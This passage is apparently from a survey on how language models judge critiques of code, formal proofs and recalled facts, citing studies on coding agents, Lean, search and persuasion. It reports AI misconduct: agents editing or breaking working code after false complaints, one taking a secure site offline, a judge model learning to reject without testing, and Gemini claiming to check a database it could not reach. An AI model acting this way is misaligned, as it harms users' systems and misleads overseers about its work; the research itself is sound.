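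### Judging programs by reading and by running them

Models that only read a program often misjudge it. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), models systematically underrated correct code written by people, and 19% of their wrongful rejections came from misunderstanding what a statement in the code did. The prompt can make a large difference. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), GPT-4o's success rate on one set of short programs rose from 52.4% with a direct question to 85.4% with a prompt about comparing behaviour, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 78.0% with both.

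*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that could only read a program with models that could also run code in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. They judged 900 programs, a third of them correct, that people and models had written for 39 problems from a 2026 programming competition. For each program, the model had to say whether it was correct and, if not, produce an input that would make it fail. None of the models saw the official tests.

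| Model and method | Right verdict, easy problems | Right verdict, hard problems | Faulty programs broken, easy | Faulty programs broken, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, reading | 66.4% | 64.6% | 32.0% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, running code | 85.6% | 65.3% | 79.4% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading | 74.9% | 68.7% | 55.0% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running code | 96.3% | 77.6% | 92.8% | 65.3% |
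| Claude Opus 4.8, reading | 94.8% | 82.4% | 94.5% | 87.6% |

Running code helped both smaller models find inputs that broke faulty programs. It improved their verdicts much more on easy problems than on hard ones. A judge that rejected everything would have been right about 67% of the time, and Qwen3.6-35B's verdicts on hard problems were no better than that, with or without the sandbox. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better on the hard problems by reading than either smaller model did by running code.

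A second set contained only faulty programs, including 1,046 that had passed the standard tests until another user found an input that broke them. On these, Qwen3.6-35B found a failing input for 10.9% by reading and 31.5% by running code. But it rejected fewer programs when it ran code, 67.4% compared with 87.6%, probably because it took passing its own tests as a sign that a program was correct. Passing tests can't prove that, just as small cases can't prove a general claim in mathematics.

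Deng and colleagues then trained Qwen3.6-35B to judge programs this way. At first they rewarded only correct verdicts, and since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model learned to reject most programs without testing them. Its average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to less than one. They fixed this by giving only 0.05 of the reward for a correct rejection and 0.75 for an input that broke the program. The trained model reached 84.5% on the hard problems.

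A critic can find an input that makes a program fail and still explain the fault incorrectly, as the median example shows. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of the trained model's diagnoses. Among programs that compiled, the model had supplied a working counterexample with 71.6% of its correct diagnoses and 10.3% of its wrong or empty ones.

### How agents respond to bug reports and review comments

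Many review comments are wrong or unwanted. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments from CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer, along with the developers' replies. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%. Some rejected comments were invalid, and others were redundant, out of scope or contrary to the developers' intentions. In one case from *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), an agent warned that a change had removed required Java setup steps and would break the build, and the developer replied that those steps had never existed. A coding agent that receives such comments must be able to reject them.

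Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested agents on outdated bug reports. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects with tests for judging each fix, and applied the correct fix before the agent started. Across five models, agents still changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases. They also gave two of the agents 150 tasks in which a weaker model had tried and failed to fix the bug, so the report was still valid. In the table, an edit to the code counts as accepting the report.

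| Agent and instructions | Edited when the bug was still there (valid report) | Edited when the bug was gone (invalid report) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 29.3% | 35.0% | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to reproduce the bug, then fix it or change nothing | 18.7% | 19.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 22.7% | 39.5% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, told to reproduce the bug, then fix it or change nothing | 6.4% | 11.5% | −0.3 |

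Neither agent was more likely to edit code that still had the bug than code that didn't. The longer instructions made both agents edit less whether or not the bug was there, so they did little to help the agents tell the two cases apart. The comparison is a bit unfair to the agents, because the 150 tasks were probably harder than average and a failed fix can make a bug look solved.

Part of the agents' trouble was failing to act on what they had found. When the instructions told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the bug but didn't mention the option of changing nothing, it recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs, almost as often as with the fuller instructions (81.0%). But it left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs, compared with 80.5% with the fuller instructions. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) similarly describes agents that recognised their work was complete but started editing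 again when the user kept asking for improvements.

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested only Gemini models, using both valid and mistaken complaints. In one experiment, a simulated user sent equal shares of each while the agent was still coding. Across four models, the ordinary agents fixed the reported fault after 55.6% of valid complaints and broke something that had worked after 12.8% of mistaken ones. If we count these outcomes as accepting the critique, d′ is roughly 1.3, though this figure also depends on how well the agents edit code.

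Bui also told agents to run the relevant tests again before replying and to change only what the results showed to be broken. These agents fixed 38.1% of the reported faults and broke working code after 8.8% of mistaken complaints, which lowers d′ to about 1.1 and makes the criterion more resistant (from 0.50 to 0.83). With only about 45 valid reports in each condition, the drop in d′ could be chance, but there is no sign of the gain we would expect if checking is what agents lack. One plausible explanation is that the agents ran tests that had already passed. Those tests can't expose a fault they don't cover, so the agent has to write a new test, as in the median example.

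An agent has little to test when a complaint names no failing case. When Bui's simulated user simply objected to a patch, the agents' confidence fell about as much for requirements the patch met as for those it didn't.

Bui's remedy is to have the agent record its main claims, evidence and confidence before it sees the complaint. This worked well on finished reports and calculations, where ordinary agents spoiled 54.7% of correct work after a mistaken complaint and fixed 96% of flawed work after a valid one. With the record, agents spoiled 12% and fixed 92%, which raises d′ from about 1.6 to 2.6. Agents that wrote the record after reading the complaint still spoiled 45.3%.

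For code, the benefit is less clear. In another experiment, agents finished a patch and then received a complaint about one requirement, and hidden tests showed whether the complaint was right. With the full record, all four models did less damage after mistaken complaints, but they also made no edit after more of the valid ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored 4 of 24 valid complaints without the full record and 10 of 26 with it. The method seems to have made the agents more stubborn as well as more careful here, although Bui presents it as a way to avoid stubbornness.

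Sometimes the agent can't run a decisive test. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) falsely accused agents of causing a problem. The facts that would clear them were on systems they couldn't reach, so the sensible response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. Across fourteen models, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7). In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that the site needed the certificate and that no replacement existed, then removed it anyway, which took the secure site offline.

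Mao and colleagues tested a rule that agents must cite new, checkable evidence before undoing finished work. It cut the damage rate from 41.9% to 13.2% for the two models they tried it on. However, every accusation in the experiment was false. If a true accusation had depended on the same facts, which the agents couldn't reach, the rule would have required them to resist it too.

### What Lean settles and what it leaves open

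A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions it uses, and a critic who objects that step 12 doesn't follow is wrong. If Lean rejects the proof, the statement may still be true. The author may have made a mistake in the reasoning or just mistyped the name of a theorem.

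Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the task is to prove that x² + 1 is at least 2x for every real number x, and a model translates this into a statement about natural numbers. Lean will accept a correct proof of that statement, but the proof doesn't cover x = 0.5. A critic who points this out is right, but running Lean again won't confirm it. The problem is worse if the statement's assumptions contradict each other, because any conclusion then follows from them and Lean will accept a proof of it.

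In *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how well models catch such errors. They paired 500 mathematical statements with Lean translations, half of them correct. Of the 250 incorrect translations, 200 compiled but had the wrong meaning, and 50 didn't compile. In the table, rejecting a translation counts as accepting the critique "this doesn't say what was meant".

| Model | Wrong translations rejected | Correct translations rejected | d′ | c |
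|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8% | 4.4% | 2.65 | +0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.2% | 4.0% | 2.43 | +0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a critic | 85.6% | 11.6% | 2.26 | +0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.4% | 8.4% | 1.49 | +0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained as a critic | 83.6% | 39.6% | 1.24 | −0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 4.4% | 1.45 | +0.98 |

The untrained models all leaned towards approving translations, and GPT-4o missed most of the wrong ones. Peng and colleagues trained the two Qwen models by reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched an expert's. They highlight how many more errors the models caught afterwards, but both models also rejected more correct translations. Neither got better at telling correct translations from wrong ones, as measured by d′, so training mainly shifted their criterion towards rejection.

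A stricter critic can still be useful if the model whose work it rejects can try again. On 50 competition problems, a translation model produced a faithful statement 38% of the time on its first attempt and 54% when it retried until the code compiled. Requiring a trained critic's approval as well raised this to 84%. Most of the improvement came from the critic because the compiler can't detect a wrong meaning.

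Scores on one set of translations may not carry over to another. *MathAtlas* (2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter critic on new material, and its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 80% for definitions and 75% for theorem statements. During training, *ReForm* (2025) has a model review an earlier verdict on a translation and say whether the reasons given for it are correct. This is almost the same task as judging a critique, and it resembles the meta-verification that Shao and colleagues used for informal proofs.

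### Looking facts up

A search tool lets a model partly check a recall-based claim, but the model then has to judge the sources. Suppose a model says that the Treaty of Versailles dates from 1919 and a user objects that it dates from 1920. A search will turn up both years, because the parties signed the treaty in June 1919 and it took effect in January 1920. The model has to work out which event each page describes, which event the question was about, and whether each page is reliable.

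*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of this kind of checking. Models answered a question, looked for problems in the answer using Google or a Python interpreter, and revised it up to three times. On a set of trivia-style questions with ambiguous wording, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 62.0% with search and to 55.2% when it had to supply evidence from memory. The interpreter added much less on school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with it and to 77.0% without it. On another set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of an older model, text-davinci-003, fell from 84.0% to 80.7% whether or not it could run code.

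These experiments measured whether the final answers improved, so they don't show how well the models told valid critiques from invalid ones. The models also had few sources to weigh, because the search tool returned at most 400 characters from the top page.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether tools help judges choose the better of two answers. For long factual answers, they planted errors in one of the two. Their fact-checking tool split each answer into separate claims and searched the web for each one. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the right answer 63% of the time without the tool and 81% with it. With a more elaborate prompt that had the judge write its own answer first, the tool raised the score only from 78% to 80%, so the better prompt alone gave most of the improvement that searching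 did. The tool also relied on the model's own judgement of the search results and didn't separately check whether the pages were accurate.

Running code brought the largest gain, partly because the judges scored so badly without it. On 310 pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, the judges without tools chose the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, worse than guessing. Each wrong program came from GPT-4, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges favoured their own style of code. With code execution, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 31% to 71%, and GPT-4o's score with the elaborate prompt rose from 38% to 72%.

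Tools didn't always help. On easy programming problems, where GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97% of the time, adding tools lowered performance by up to 9%. On 116 arithmetic word problems that GPT-4o had got wrong, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the elaborate prompt without tools did better. The tools beat that prompt on another set of mathematics problems. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the tool-equipped judge's mistakes and found that it had picked an unsuitable tool in nine and was also wrong without tools in 18.

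### When the check itself is wrong

A check is reliable only if the test, formal statement or source behind it is right. For example, Python's standard library includes `median_high`, which is designed to return the larger of the two middle values in an even-length list. If the user had asked for that, the function in the first example would be correct, and a test that expected 2.5 would wrongly fail it. The model could then run the test and "confirm" the bug report about even-length lists, even though the report would be invalid.

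Tests in real benchmarks can reject correct code. Human engineers screened SWE-bench Verified to remove tasks with overly restrictive tests, as Gloaguen and colleagues describe. Even so, OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI (September 2026) in *SWE-bench Verified*. An agent that treated those failures as proof of a bug would accept an invalid critique and might break working code to pass the test.

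Tests can also be too lenient. The standard tests passed all 1,046 faulty programs in Deng and colleagues' harder set. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) describes both problems, noting that tests cover only some cases and can fail a program over superficial differences. In that study, using a model's judgement to select training examples worked about as well as using a well-structured set of tests. So a test result isn't necessarily better evidence than a careful reading, especially when nobody has checked the test.

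The same problem can be harder to spot when a model checks facts. If it looks up a disputed date and finds three pages that agree with the critic, all three may have copied the date from the same mistaken page, so their agreement may be weaker support than it looks.

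## Claims that can only be checked against memory

Suppose a model's answer gives Oslo as the host of the 1952 Winter Olympics, and a user objects that it was Cortina d'Ampezzo. Without a search tool, the model can only retrieve the answer from the same memory again, because there are no steps to redo. If it learned the wrong city in training, it will probably produce the wrong city again.

A second look can still help, because the objection gives the model something new to check against its memory. If it recalls that Cortina hosted the Games in 1956, it has a reason to reject the objection. It may also recognise the right city even if it couldn't recall it unprompted. This matters mainly for facts that a model recalls unreliably, since models rarely abandon a correct answer about something as familiar as the capital of France.

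### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Half-known facts are hard to study because nobody can easily count how often a given fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts about subjects such as politics, medicine and religion. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote each fact in ten ways and trained eight open models on the sentences. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and came from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), with a smaller and a larger model from each.

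The training material contained only statements. After each pass through it, the researchers asked the models what the cure was, whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and whether some other substance was.

Models in every family learned to judge the claims before they could produce the answers. For a while, a model could tell the real cure from a wrong one much better than chance but could almost never name it. A model at that stage could judge a correction it could not have come up with. More training usually closed the gap, although the smaller Phi-4 model kept one throughout. The training loss, the error measure developers normally watch, could fall steadily the whole time, so it did not show when the gap opened or closed.

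Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts to see what they would forget. The models quickly forgot how to state the invented facts, but their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point, especially in larger models and those trained longer on the facts. So a model that can no longer produce an answer may still recognise it when a user supplies it.

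In the last part of the experiment, the researchers rewrote every training sentence to name a new answer, as if the facts had changed, and continued training. The models soon gave only the new answer when asked the question, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. None of the new sentences included a statement that the old answer was wrong, and real news often omits this too. For example, a report about a company's new chief executive may not mention that the previous one has left. A model in this state could reject invented corrections quite reliably and still accept an outdated one.

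Commercial models show a weaker form of the same problem. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a song had held a given place in the Billboard Hot 100, the US singles chart, in a given week. When the song was wrong, it was either a random one from the top ten or the one that had held the same place a few weeks earlier or later. The odds that a model rejected a wrong song were roughly 40% lower if the song had held that place in a nearby week. The models made this mistake most often with songs only one week away.

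### A disputed basketball score

For real facts, the researchers used topics that get different amounts of coverage. The closing value of the S&P 500, a US share index, gets a lot. Scores from the NBA, the US basketball league, get less, and winning lottery numbers get very little. The researchers took examples from 2002 to 2024 and asked models to state each value, judge the true value and judge a false one.

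Where coverage was very thin, the models could neither state the value nor judge it. With somewhat more coverage, they could often judge a value that they couldn't state. With heavy coverage they could do both, which may be why an earlier study found no gap on a standard set of factual questions. The models tended to be closer to doing both for recent events than for older ones. They reached that point sooner for share prices than for basketball scores, and never reached it for lottery numbers.

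Davidson and colleagues illustrate the middle regime with an example in which Alice and Bob disagree about the final score of a 2013 NBA game, and Alice is right. When asked for the score of a game from that period, GPT 5.4 answers correctly about 50% of the time. When asked to judge a proposed score, it accepts the true one 80% of the time and rejects a false one 88% of the time. If it judges Alice's and Bob's scores separately, there are four possible outcomes.

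| | Rejects Bob's false score | Accepts Bob's false score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts Alice's true score | 70.4%: Alice wins | 9.6%: both accepted |
| Rejects Alice's true score | 17.6%: neither accepted | 2.4%: Bob wins |

The model backs exactly one person about 73% of the time, and 97% of those times it picks Alice. If we treat Alice's score as a valid correction and Bob's as an invalid one, d′ is about 2.0. That is impressive given that the model can recall only half of the scores and the false scores were within ten points of the true ones.

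These percentages come from multiplying the two rates, which assumes that the model's two verdicts are independent. They probably aren't, because both are guesses when the model remembers nothing about a game and both are likely to be right when it remembers the game well. The model also had no answer of its own to defend, and neither Alice nor Bob was pressing it to agree.

A model may also base its verdict on a guess about the prompt instead of on memory. In one reply, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it couldn't look up a set of lottery numbers, then accepted them because statements in prompts of this kind often match the dataset they came from. In another, it concluded that such specific numbers were probably a made-up test. Several models declined to state some values, but none of them ever declined to judge one. The Gemini models also often wrote that they were checking a database, though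 as far as the researchers knew, the models had no access to one. A user who reads that a model has "checked" a fact therefore can't assume that it did more than try to recall it.

When a fact is poorly covered, a second model's agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted a false basketball score in 17.2% of cases, more than twice as often as they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. This must be partly because some games are obscure for every model.

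### Judging its own answer

Alice and Bob each offered a score, but a user who says only "that's wrong" gives the model nothing to recognise, so it has to judge the answer it has already given. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) explain why this is difficult in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. A model that gives its most probable answer can't use that same probability to discover that the answer is wrong. It needs a second assessment at least partly separate from the process that produced the answer. People seem to have one, because someone trying to recall a name can often tell that the name they just suggested is wrong.

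Researchers had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer 7,227 trivia questions without reasoning first. They then showed it each of its answers and asked whether it was correct. It called 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. They also had it judge wrong answers that it hadn't written.

| Wrong answers the model judged | Accepted as correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
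| Its own | 68% | 1.67 | +1.34 |
| Supplied, plausible | about 31% | 2.57 | +0.78 |
| Supplied, unrelated to the question | about 1% | 5.08 | +0.14 |

The acceptance rates for supplied answers are calculated from the published d′ and c. Kumaran and colleagues count confirming an answer as a "yes", so the negative criterion they report means a bias towards confirming. The table counts calling the answer wrong as accepting a critique, which reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ the same. Counted this way, the model accepted the critique "your answer is wrong" only 32% of the time when it was true and 2% of the time when it was false. It distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, but it was strongly biased towards confirming its answers.

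The higher d′ for supplied answers may have little to do with who wrote them. The model's own wrong answers are, by definition, the ones that looked best given what it remembered, and they all belong to questions on which its memory failed. A supplied wrong answer can belong to a question that the model could have answered correctly, and then the model only has to notice that the supplied answer differs from its own. This helps when a user proposes a wrong replacement for a right answer. When the model's own answer is wrong, the first row of the table describes its situation.

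Kumaran and colleagues also looked for the second assessment inside the model. As a model reads or writes each token, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations at the line break just after the answer, before the model had read the request to check it. Given two wrong answers, one that the model later confirmed and one that it later rejected, the classifier could tell which was which about 96% of the time. The best combination of outward signs, such as the model's stated confidence and the probability it had given the answer, was right 72% of the time.

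A further test showed that the model can use this signal. When the researchers scrambled the model's representation of its answer, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on a sample of 1,000 questions. Restoring only the activations at the line break raised it to 0.89. Removing those activations from an otherwise intact model did not hurt performance, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

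After judging each answer, the model answered the question again, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Random variation between attempts can't explain the gain, because the model always gave its most probable answer. It replaced 97% of the wrong answers it had judged wrong and 27% of the wrong answers it had judged correct, but only about a third of the replacements were right. A model can recognise that an answer is wrong without being able to recall the right one, which is one reason a critique that names the correct answer is more useful than one that only objects.

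This experiment included no objections, so it measures self-checking without social pressure. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had nearly the same sensitivity on its own answers (1.63). Both models are old and modest by late-2026 standards.

### Whether thinking helps a model remember

A model has nothing to work out when it recalls a single fact, so it isn't obvious how thinking could help. Two large studies appear to disagree about whether it does.

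Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked whether models get facts wrong because they never stored them (an empty shelf) or because they can't recall them (a lost key). They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that originally led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, one question was where Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question was which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

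GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With thinking, that fell to 11–12%. Across the models designed for reasoning, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of those it hadn't stored. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from retrieving facts that are already stored.

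A model counts as knowing a fact only if it answers all four questions about it correctly, so these figures shouldn't be read as ordinary accuracy. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for facts from little-read pages and by 11 for facts from popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

Calderon and colleagues also found that nearly all the models did worse on reversed questions when they had to recall the answer. Reversed questions were no harder when the models only had to recognise the answer among four options, and nine of the thirteen models did better on them. A user's correction can help similarly, by supplying an answer the model couldn't recall. Choosing from a list is easier than judging a single correction, however, because the list is guaranteed to contain the right answer.

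Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They gave fourteen reasoning models three sets of factual questions, with no search tool, and varied how long the models reasoned. Most of the models became no more accurate when they reasoned longer. For example, o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in its score.

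Some models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer, mainly because they attempted questions they would otherwise have declined. On SimpleQA questions, gpt-oss-20b's rate of wrong answers rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new mistakes were on questions it had previously left unanswered. In one case it began by suggesting that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then made up supporting details, treated the date as fairly certain and wrongly gave it as the answer. The same could presumably happen with a date suggested by a user, though Zhao and colleagues didn't test that.

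They also offer a mathematical reason for expecting little from longer reasoning. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, M the trained model and R the model's final answer. Then:

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that a model's final answer can't contain more information about the fact than training put into the model, however long it reasons. If a question has m equally likely answers, this sets a minimum error rate:

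P(R ≠ A) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M | c) + log 2) / log m

Suppose a model is asked which day of the year an obscure person was born, and it learned nothing about this. Then I is 0, m is 365 and the model must be wrong at least 88% of the time. The bound is loose, since pure guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time. The result applies when the fact can't be worked out from other facts and the model gets no outside help. A user's critique is outside help. If the user knows the birthday, the critique contains information the model could not have worked out itself, although the model still has to decide whether to believe it.

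The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Calderon and colleagues compare no thinking with thinking, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compare some thinking with more. When Zhao and colleagues did switch thinking off, they also found that having it on helped a lot. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA was 20.1% with almost no reasoning and 41.4% with a low level of it, and its wrong answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9%. So a little thinking may be enough for a model to recall most of what it can.

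What a model has stored probably matters too. Thinking didn't help Qwen3-14B on SimpleQA (4.0% correct without it, 3.4% with it), perhaps because such a small model hasn't stored the facts. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish questions on which a model lacks information from those on which it has the information but fails to use it. They found that more reasoning helped GPT-5 mini when it could search.

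Running Calderon and colleagues' questions at several levels of reasoning effort would test this reconciliation. If it is right, accuracy on stored facts should jump when thinking is switched on and then level off, while accuracy on facts that aren't stored should hardly change at any level. If accuracy on stored facts kept climbing with effort, Zhao and colleagues' conclusion would apply mainly to facts that models never learned.

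Both studies are about producing answers. Davidson and colleagues also tested how effort affects judging answers, but they only raised it from low to medium. The table pools their results on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, and its d′ values are calculated from the published averages using the usual formula.

| Model | True values accepted, low → medium effort | False values accepted, low → medium effort | d′, low → medium effort |
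|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 82% → 90% | 36% → 39% | 1.3 → 1.6 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 71% → 91% | 46% → 57% | 0.7 → 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% → 86% | 17% → 16% | 1.9 → 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% → 90% | 25% → 23% | 1.9 → 2.0 |

More effort didn't close the gap between judging and producing. GPT 5.4 stated the right value 45% of the time at both effort levels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 65% to 64%. Davidson and colleagues conclude that effort made no meaningful difference to judging either. The d′ values rose slightly with more effort, but they combine easy and hard topics, so small changes mean little. The smallest models didn't show the same rise. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's d′ fell, and GPT 5.4 nano's stayed below zero.

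The clearest change was in how readily the GPT models accepted corrections. With more effort, GPT 5.4 mini accepted many more true values but also more false ones, and its criterion moved from about −0.2 to −0.8. Raising the effort would therefore not have protected this model from false corrections.

### Right and wrong persuasion

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment in this section in which a user argues with the model. Nine models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers professional and academic subjects such as law and health. If a model's answer was right, a simulated user argued for a plausible wrong option over three turns, and if it was wrong, the user argued for the right one. The user either just repeated the claim or used one of six persuasive techniques, such as citing evidence, invoking an expert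 or appealing to emotion.

MMLU-Pro mixes recall with reasoning, so it doesn't test memory alone. The table shows how often five of the models had switched by the third turn. The last two rows show the results of training one of them further.

| Model | Switched after a right correction | Switched after a wrong one | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 51.1% | 1.02 | −0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.4% | 71.3% | 1.24 | −1.18 |
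| Qwen2-7B | 85.0% | 67.8% | 0.57 | −0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6% | 89.7% | 0.72 | −1.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 96.7% | 0.41 | −2.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to resist | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.44 | +1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to resist and accept | 89.4% | 73.5% | 0.62 | −0.94 |

GPT-4o resisted wrong corrections best of the untrained models, but it was no better than GPT-4o mini at telling right corrections from wrong ones. Its advantage came from switching answers less readily. Likewise, Qwen2.5-7B looks much more gullible than its predecessor, Qwen2-7B, but its d′, which measures how well it tells right corrections from wrong ones, is slightly higher. Tan and colleagues see a worrying trend towards sycophancy in newer open models. On these questions, the newer Qwen model switched more readily but was no worse at judging corrections.

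GPT-4o kept only 49% of its correct answers under misleading persuasion, which is poor but better than the 27.3% they report. They describe 27.3% as how often it kept its correct answer, but that figure is its accuracy across all the questions, and it had answered only 55.9% of them correctly to begin with.

As in Kim and Khashabi's experiment, some of the d′ in the table may reflect doubt about the original answer, and the values for models that nearly always switched are imprecise.

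Adding evidence to a correction did little to help the models judge it. Tan and colleagues pooled the MMLU-Pro results with those from a set of safety questions. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together, merely repeating the correction persuaded them 78.1% of the time when the user was right and 32.2% when the user was wrong. Citing evidence raised both rates, to 85.8% and 40.9%, so d′ hardly changed (1.2 and 1.3). That makes sense if a model can't look up the evidence, because it has to check a false statistic against the same memory as the false claim it supports.

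Training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist persuasion made it reject almost everything and did not change its d′. Training it on both kinds of persuasion raised d′ from 0.41 to 0.62, but the model still accepted nearly three-quarters of the wrong corrections.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, found the same problem a year earlier, using trivia questions that depend much more on memory. Two small models debated each question, each trying several replies at every turn. The researchers scored a reply by how many correct answers it contained or later led to, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Balanced training used equal numbers of examples where a model should hold firm and examples where it should give way.

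Before this training, Llama-3.1-70B ended with the right answer in 54.5% of the cases where it should have held firm and 61.5% of those where it should have given way. Training only on resistance cut the second figure to 13.7%. It also didn't improve the first figure, partly because some versions of the model started refusing to answer. Balanced training raised the two figures to 80.4% and 68.7%. If we treat every wrong final answer as a wrong verdict on the other model's claim, d′ rose from about 0.4 to 1.3.

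Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what determined whether Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model with the balanced training, would switch. They considered how confident each side sounded, how much the model's answers varied, whether the proposed answer was right, and the probability the model assigned to each of the two answers. Only the two probabilities mattered, and a formula that used nothing else predicted the model's decision 96% of the time. The model seems to have learned to choose the answer it recognizes as more familiar, largely regardless of how confidently each side argued. A popular misconception can look more familiar than the truth, and the model will then choose the misconception.

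### What a critic can add

Objections are most useful when they point out something the model couldn't have found by itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how often that happens. They planted errors in answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, by swapping causes with effects, deleting crucial details, replacing names or numbers, or reversing logical conditions. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with or without feedback from a simulated user. The table shows how often they fixed the planted error. The results for the weaker kinds of feedback come from a sample of 100 requests for each type of error.

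| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is an error | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the error is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Both models found many of the errors without help. Full feedback eliminated about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Flash's remaining failures and slightly fewer of Qwen3-8B's. In 1,000 real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. Those figures are less reliable because the automatic grader often disagreed with human annotators about whether a real complaint had been resolved.

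The simulated feedback was always meant to be correct, so the table measures only uptake. In a separate test that comes closer to measuring judgement, Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash pairs of revised answers, only one of which had fixed the error, and asked which was better. It chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error by itself, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. The paper's title goes too far in saying that models can't detect what feedback tells them, but they do detect it less well when they need the feedback to fix the error.

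Most of these errors could in principle be checked by reasoning or by running code. A model that never learned a fact has even less to go on, so it may fail to notice that a user's correction is wrong, just as it failed to find its own mistake. To measure that, researchers would have to give models both right and wrong corrections to facts they had learned, partly learned or never encountered. Davidson and colleagues' invented facts would suit this well, because the researchers control what each model has had the chance to learn.

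## Claims with no agreed answer

Which city hosted the 1952 Winter Olympics is a matter of record, even if a model misremembers it. But no record or calculation can settle whether a reader is right to object that an essay is sentimental. A model still has to respond to such objections, which often come mixed with others it could check.

### One critique of an essay

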